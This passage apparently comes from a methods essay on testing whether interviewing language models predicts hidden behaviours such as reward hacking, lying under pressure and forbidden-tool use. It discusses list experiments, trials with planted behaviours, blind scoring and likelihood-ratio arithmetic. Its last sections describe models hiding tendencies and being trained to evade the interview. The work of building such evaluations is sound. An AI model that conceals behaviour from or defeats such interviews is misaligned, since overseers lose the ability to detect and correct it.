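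Chupilkin (2026) got more striking results in *Hidden Topics*. He gave three models four simple statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and asked how many they agreed with. In some versions he added a fifth, saying that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified, and he ran each version 100 times. The counts implied that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with all four sensitive statements at least some of the time. When he asked directly, Claude approved of none and Gemini only of surveillance. GPT-5 approved of surveillance under both methods and showed almost no agreement with the rest. Adding "The Sun rises in the West" didn't change the counts, so a longer list alone does not explain the result.

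That check used a plainly false statement, which a model can easily leave out of its count. A harmless but debatable statement would better test whether models count unclear items inconsistently. Chupilkin also had no data on the models' behaviour to compare with the counts. A model that agrees surveillance can sometimes be justified may still refuse to help someone carry it out. List experiments may be useful for finding topics on which a model's answers depend on the format, but they have not yet predicted a model's behaviour.

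Indirect questions can backfire. In one survey method, people judge short stories in which details such as a character's race or gender vary, instead of being asked about race or gender directly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) suggests that merely mentioning a disadvantaged group in such a story may trigger the approved answer a model learned in post-training.

### Wordings that predicted models' behaviour better

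Simpler designs were more successful. Questions about a specific act work better than questions about a trait, but the wording should describe the act without condemning it. Models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests predicted less reward hacking from themselves when the question explained what was wrong with it. An evaluator could instead ask how often the model would pick the option worth the most points.

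Asking models which of two situations is more likely to trigger a behaviour helped most where they otherwise denied everything. This raised the average correlation from 0.00 to 0.21 for using forbidden tools and from 0.08 to 0.35 for lying under pressure. It also seemed to work better when models could reason before answering.

| Model | Paired comparison without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
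| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Each figure is an average over a handful of evaluations, so the exact sizes mean little, but all three models improved. A comparison ranks situations without showing how often a behavior occurs in each, so it may be most useful for deciding which situations to stage first.

Generic-agent questions also did better than plain self-report, though the result depended on their wording. In a test on the six smaller models, answers to questions about "you" had an average correlation of 0.11 with behaviour. Changing only the subject of the final question to a generic agent raised this to 0.19, but also rewriting the whole description in the third person lowered it to 0.06. The evaluator should therefore describe the situation as if the model were in it, and switch to AI agents in general only in the final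 question. Averaging a model's answers to the two kinds of question predicted behaviour no better than using the generic question alone.

Letting a model answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about its values helps keep weak preferences from distorting the ranking. Mahajan and colleagues found that with this option, more capable models' rankings also tended to match their choices better (rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models).

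### How to run a trial

A trial needs some models with a known hidden behaviour and some clean models without it. The clean models should have had a similar amount of harmless training. Otherwise the interview may detect only retraining rather than the hidden behaviour.

The evaluator must also check that the model has learned the planted behaviour. One earlier team trained a model to believe that its user was female, but *Did you lie?* tested that model on new tasks and found that it assumed a male user 23% of the time. If a model has not fully learned the behaviour, some of its denials may be true, and the trial will wrongly count them as failures of the interview.

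False confessions need as much attention as missed behaviours. *Did you lie?* pairs questions about each secret with similar questions about things the model has no secret about. It asks the gender models 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 control questions about other things, such as the user's age or hair colour. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each altered model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, so whether a given denial was a lie depended on which model gave it. When building training data for its follow-up probe, *Did you lie?* discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed. That is reasonable for training a probe, but an evaluator testing an interview has to count those cases as errors.

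Whoever conducts or scores the interviews should not know which models are altered. An interviewer who knows may press those models harder, and a scorer who knows may read an ambiguous reply as an admission. The evaluator should therefore write the scoring rules in advance, mix the transcripts together and remove anything that identifies the model.

Evaluators also need to keep some questions, and preferably whole behaviours, out of the design process. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 expectations before scoring their final test. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. For example, generating new scenarios from the exact test items had improved predictions by 0.22 during development, but on the final test the change was −0.01. If they had reported only the development results, readers would have believed in a method that doesn't work.

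Predictions from the interview must also be more accurate than predictions made without questioning the model. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, other models' behaviour predicted a model's behaviour better than any way of asking the model about it. For a yes-or-no question about one model, the comparison could be a judgement based on its training records, which the evaluator may already have.

### A worked example

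Suppose an evaluator interviews 20 altered models and 20 clean ones, and the interview flags 12 of the altered models and 3 of the clean ones. The sensitivity is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.15, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 0.60/0.15 = 4. A pass multiplies them by 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47. If the evaluator put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 5% before the interview (odds of 1 to 19), a flag raises it to 17% and a pass lowers it to 2.4%.

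These figures look more precise than they are. If the interview had flagged 2 clean models instead of 3, a flag would multiply the odds by 6, and if it had flagged 4, by 3. When a out of m altered models and b out of n clean ones give a certain result, an approximate 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

k = exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)).

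For a flag, a is 12, b is 3, and m and n are both 20, which makes k about 3.0. For a pass, a is 8 and b is 17, which makes k about 1.8.

| Result | Multiplies the odds by | 95% interval | Chance of danger, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 4 | 1.3 to 12 | 17% (6.5% to 39%) |
| Pass | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.83 | 2.4% (1.4% to 4.2%) |

A flag could therefore be almost uninformative or quite alarming. With 400 models and the same rates, the interval for a flag would narrow to 2.8–5.7. Even that interval holds only if the models are independent. If the 20 altered models cover only four behaviours, with five copies of each, the trial may show little more than how the interview performs on those four.

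Comparing the interview with a baseline can further change how much its flags count as evidence. Suppose that training records alone identify 10 of the altered models and wrongly flag 1 clean one. The interview flags 9 of those 10 altered models but only 3 of the 10 that the records missed, and its 3 false alarms are all among the 19 clean models that the records did not flag. For a model the records did not flag, a flag from the interview then multiplies the odds that it was altered by (3/10)/(3/19), or about 1.9, instead of the 4 calculated across all the models.

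### Dangers that nobody planted

The sensitivity of 0.60 also depends on which behaviours the experimenters chose. Suppose 12 of the altered models have habits that appear in every conversation, such as flattery, and the interview flags 11 of them. The other 8 misbehave only under a rare condition, and the interview flags 1 of them, which brings the total to 12 out of 20. If the real danger is like the rare-condition group, the interview's sensitivity to it is only 1/8, or 0.125. That is slightly below the false-alarm rate of 0.15, so a flag would be no evidence of danger. An evaluator should report results separately for each kind of behaviour and use the figure for the kind that most resembles the danger being tested for.

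Some dangers may not resemble any planted behaviour closely enough for a trial's results to apply. A side effect of training may lack the common theme that makes planted behaviours easier to describe, and a model that developed a dangerous tendency by itself might also have learned to hide it in interviews. *Did you lie?* notes that researchers have no real examples of highly capable misaligned models to test their methods on. The false-alarm rate may also differ from the trial's if the model under investigation is more likely than the trial's clean models to confess to things it hasn't done.

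Personnel researchers made a related mistake for decades. About 80% of their studies tested people who already had the job, but they routinely adjusted the results with figures from studies of applicants. Sackett and colleagues found that this had greatly exaggerated how well many hiring methods work. They recommend adjusting results only when there is a sound basis for estimating how large the adjustment should be. An evaluator who has tested an interview only on models with planted behaviours should likewise report the results for those models without extending them to other dangers.

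A tougher trial would use two teams. One would build models that hide a behaviour and train them to get past the interview, and the other would try to identify them without too many false alarms. If the interview flags 12 of 20 such models before the evasion training and 4 of 20 after it, its sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.20. If it also flags 3 of 20 clean models, a flag after the training multiplies the odds that a model has the hidden behaviour by only 1.3. For a model that may have learned to hide its behaviour, the developer should use the results from after the evasion training.
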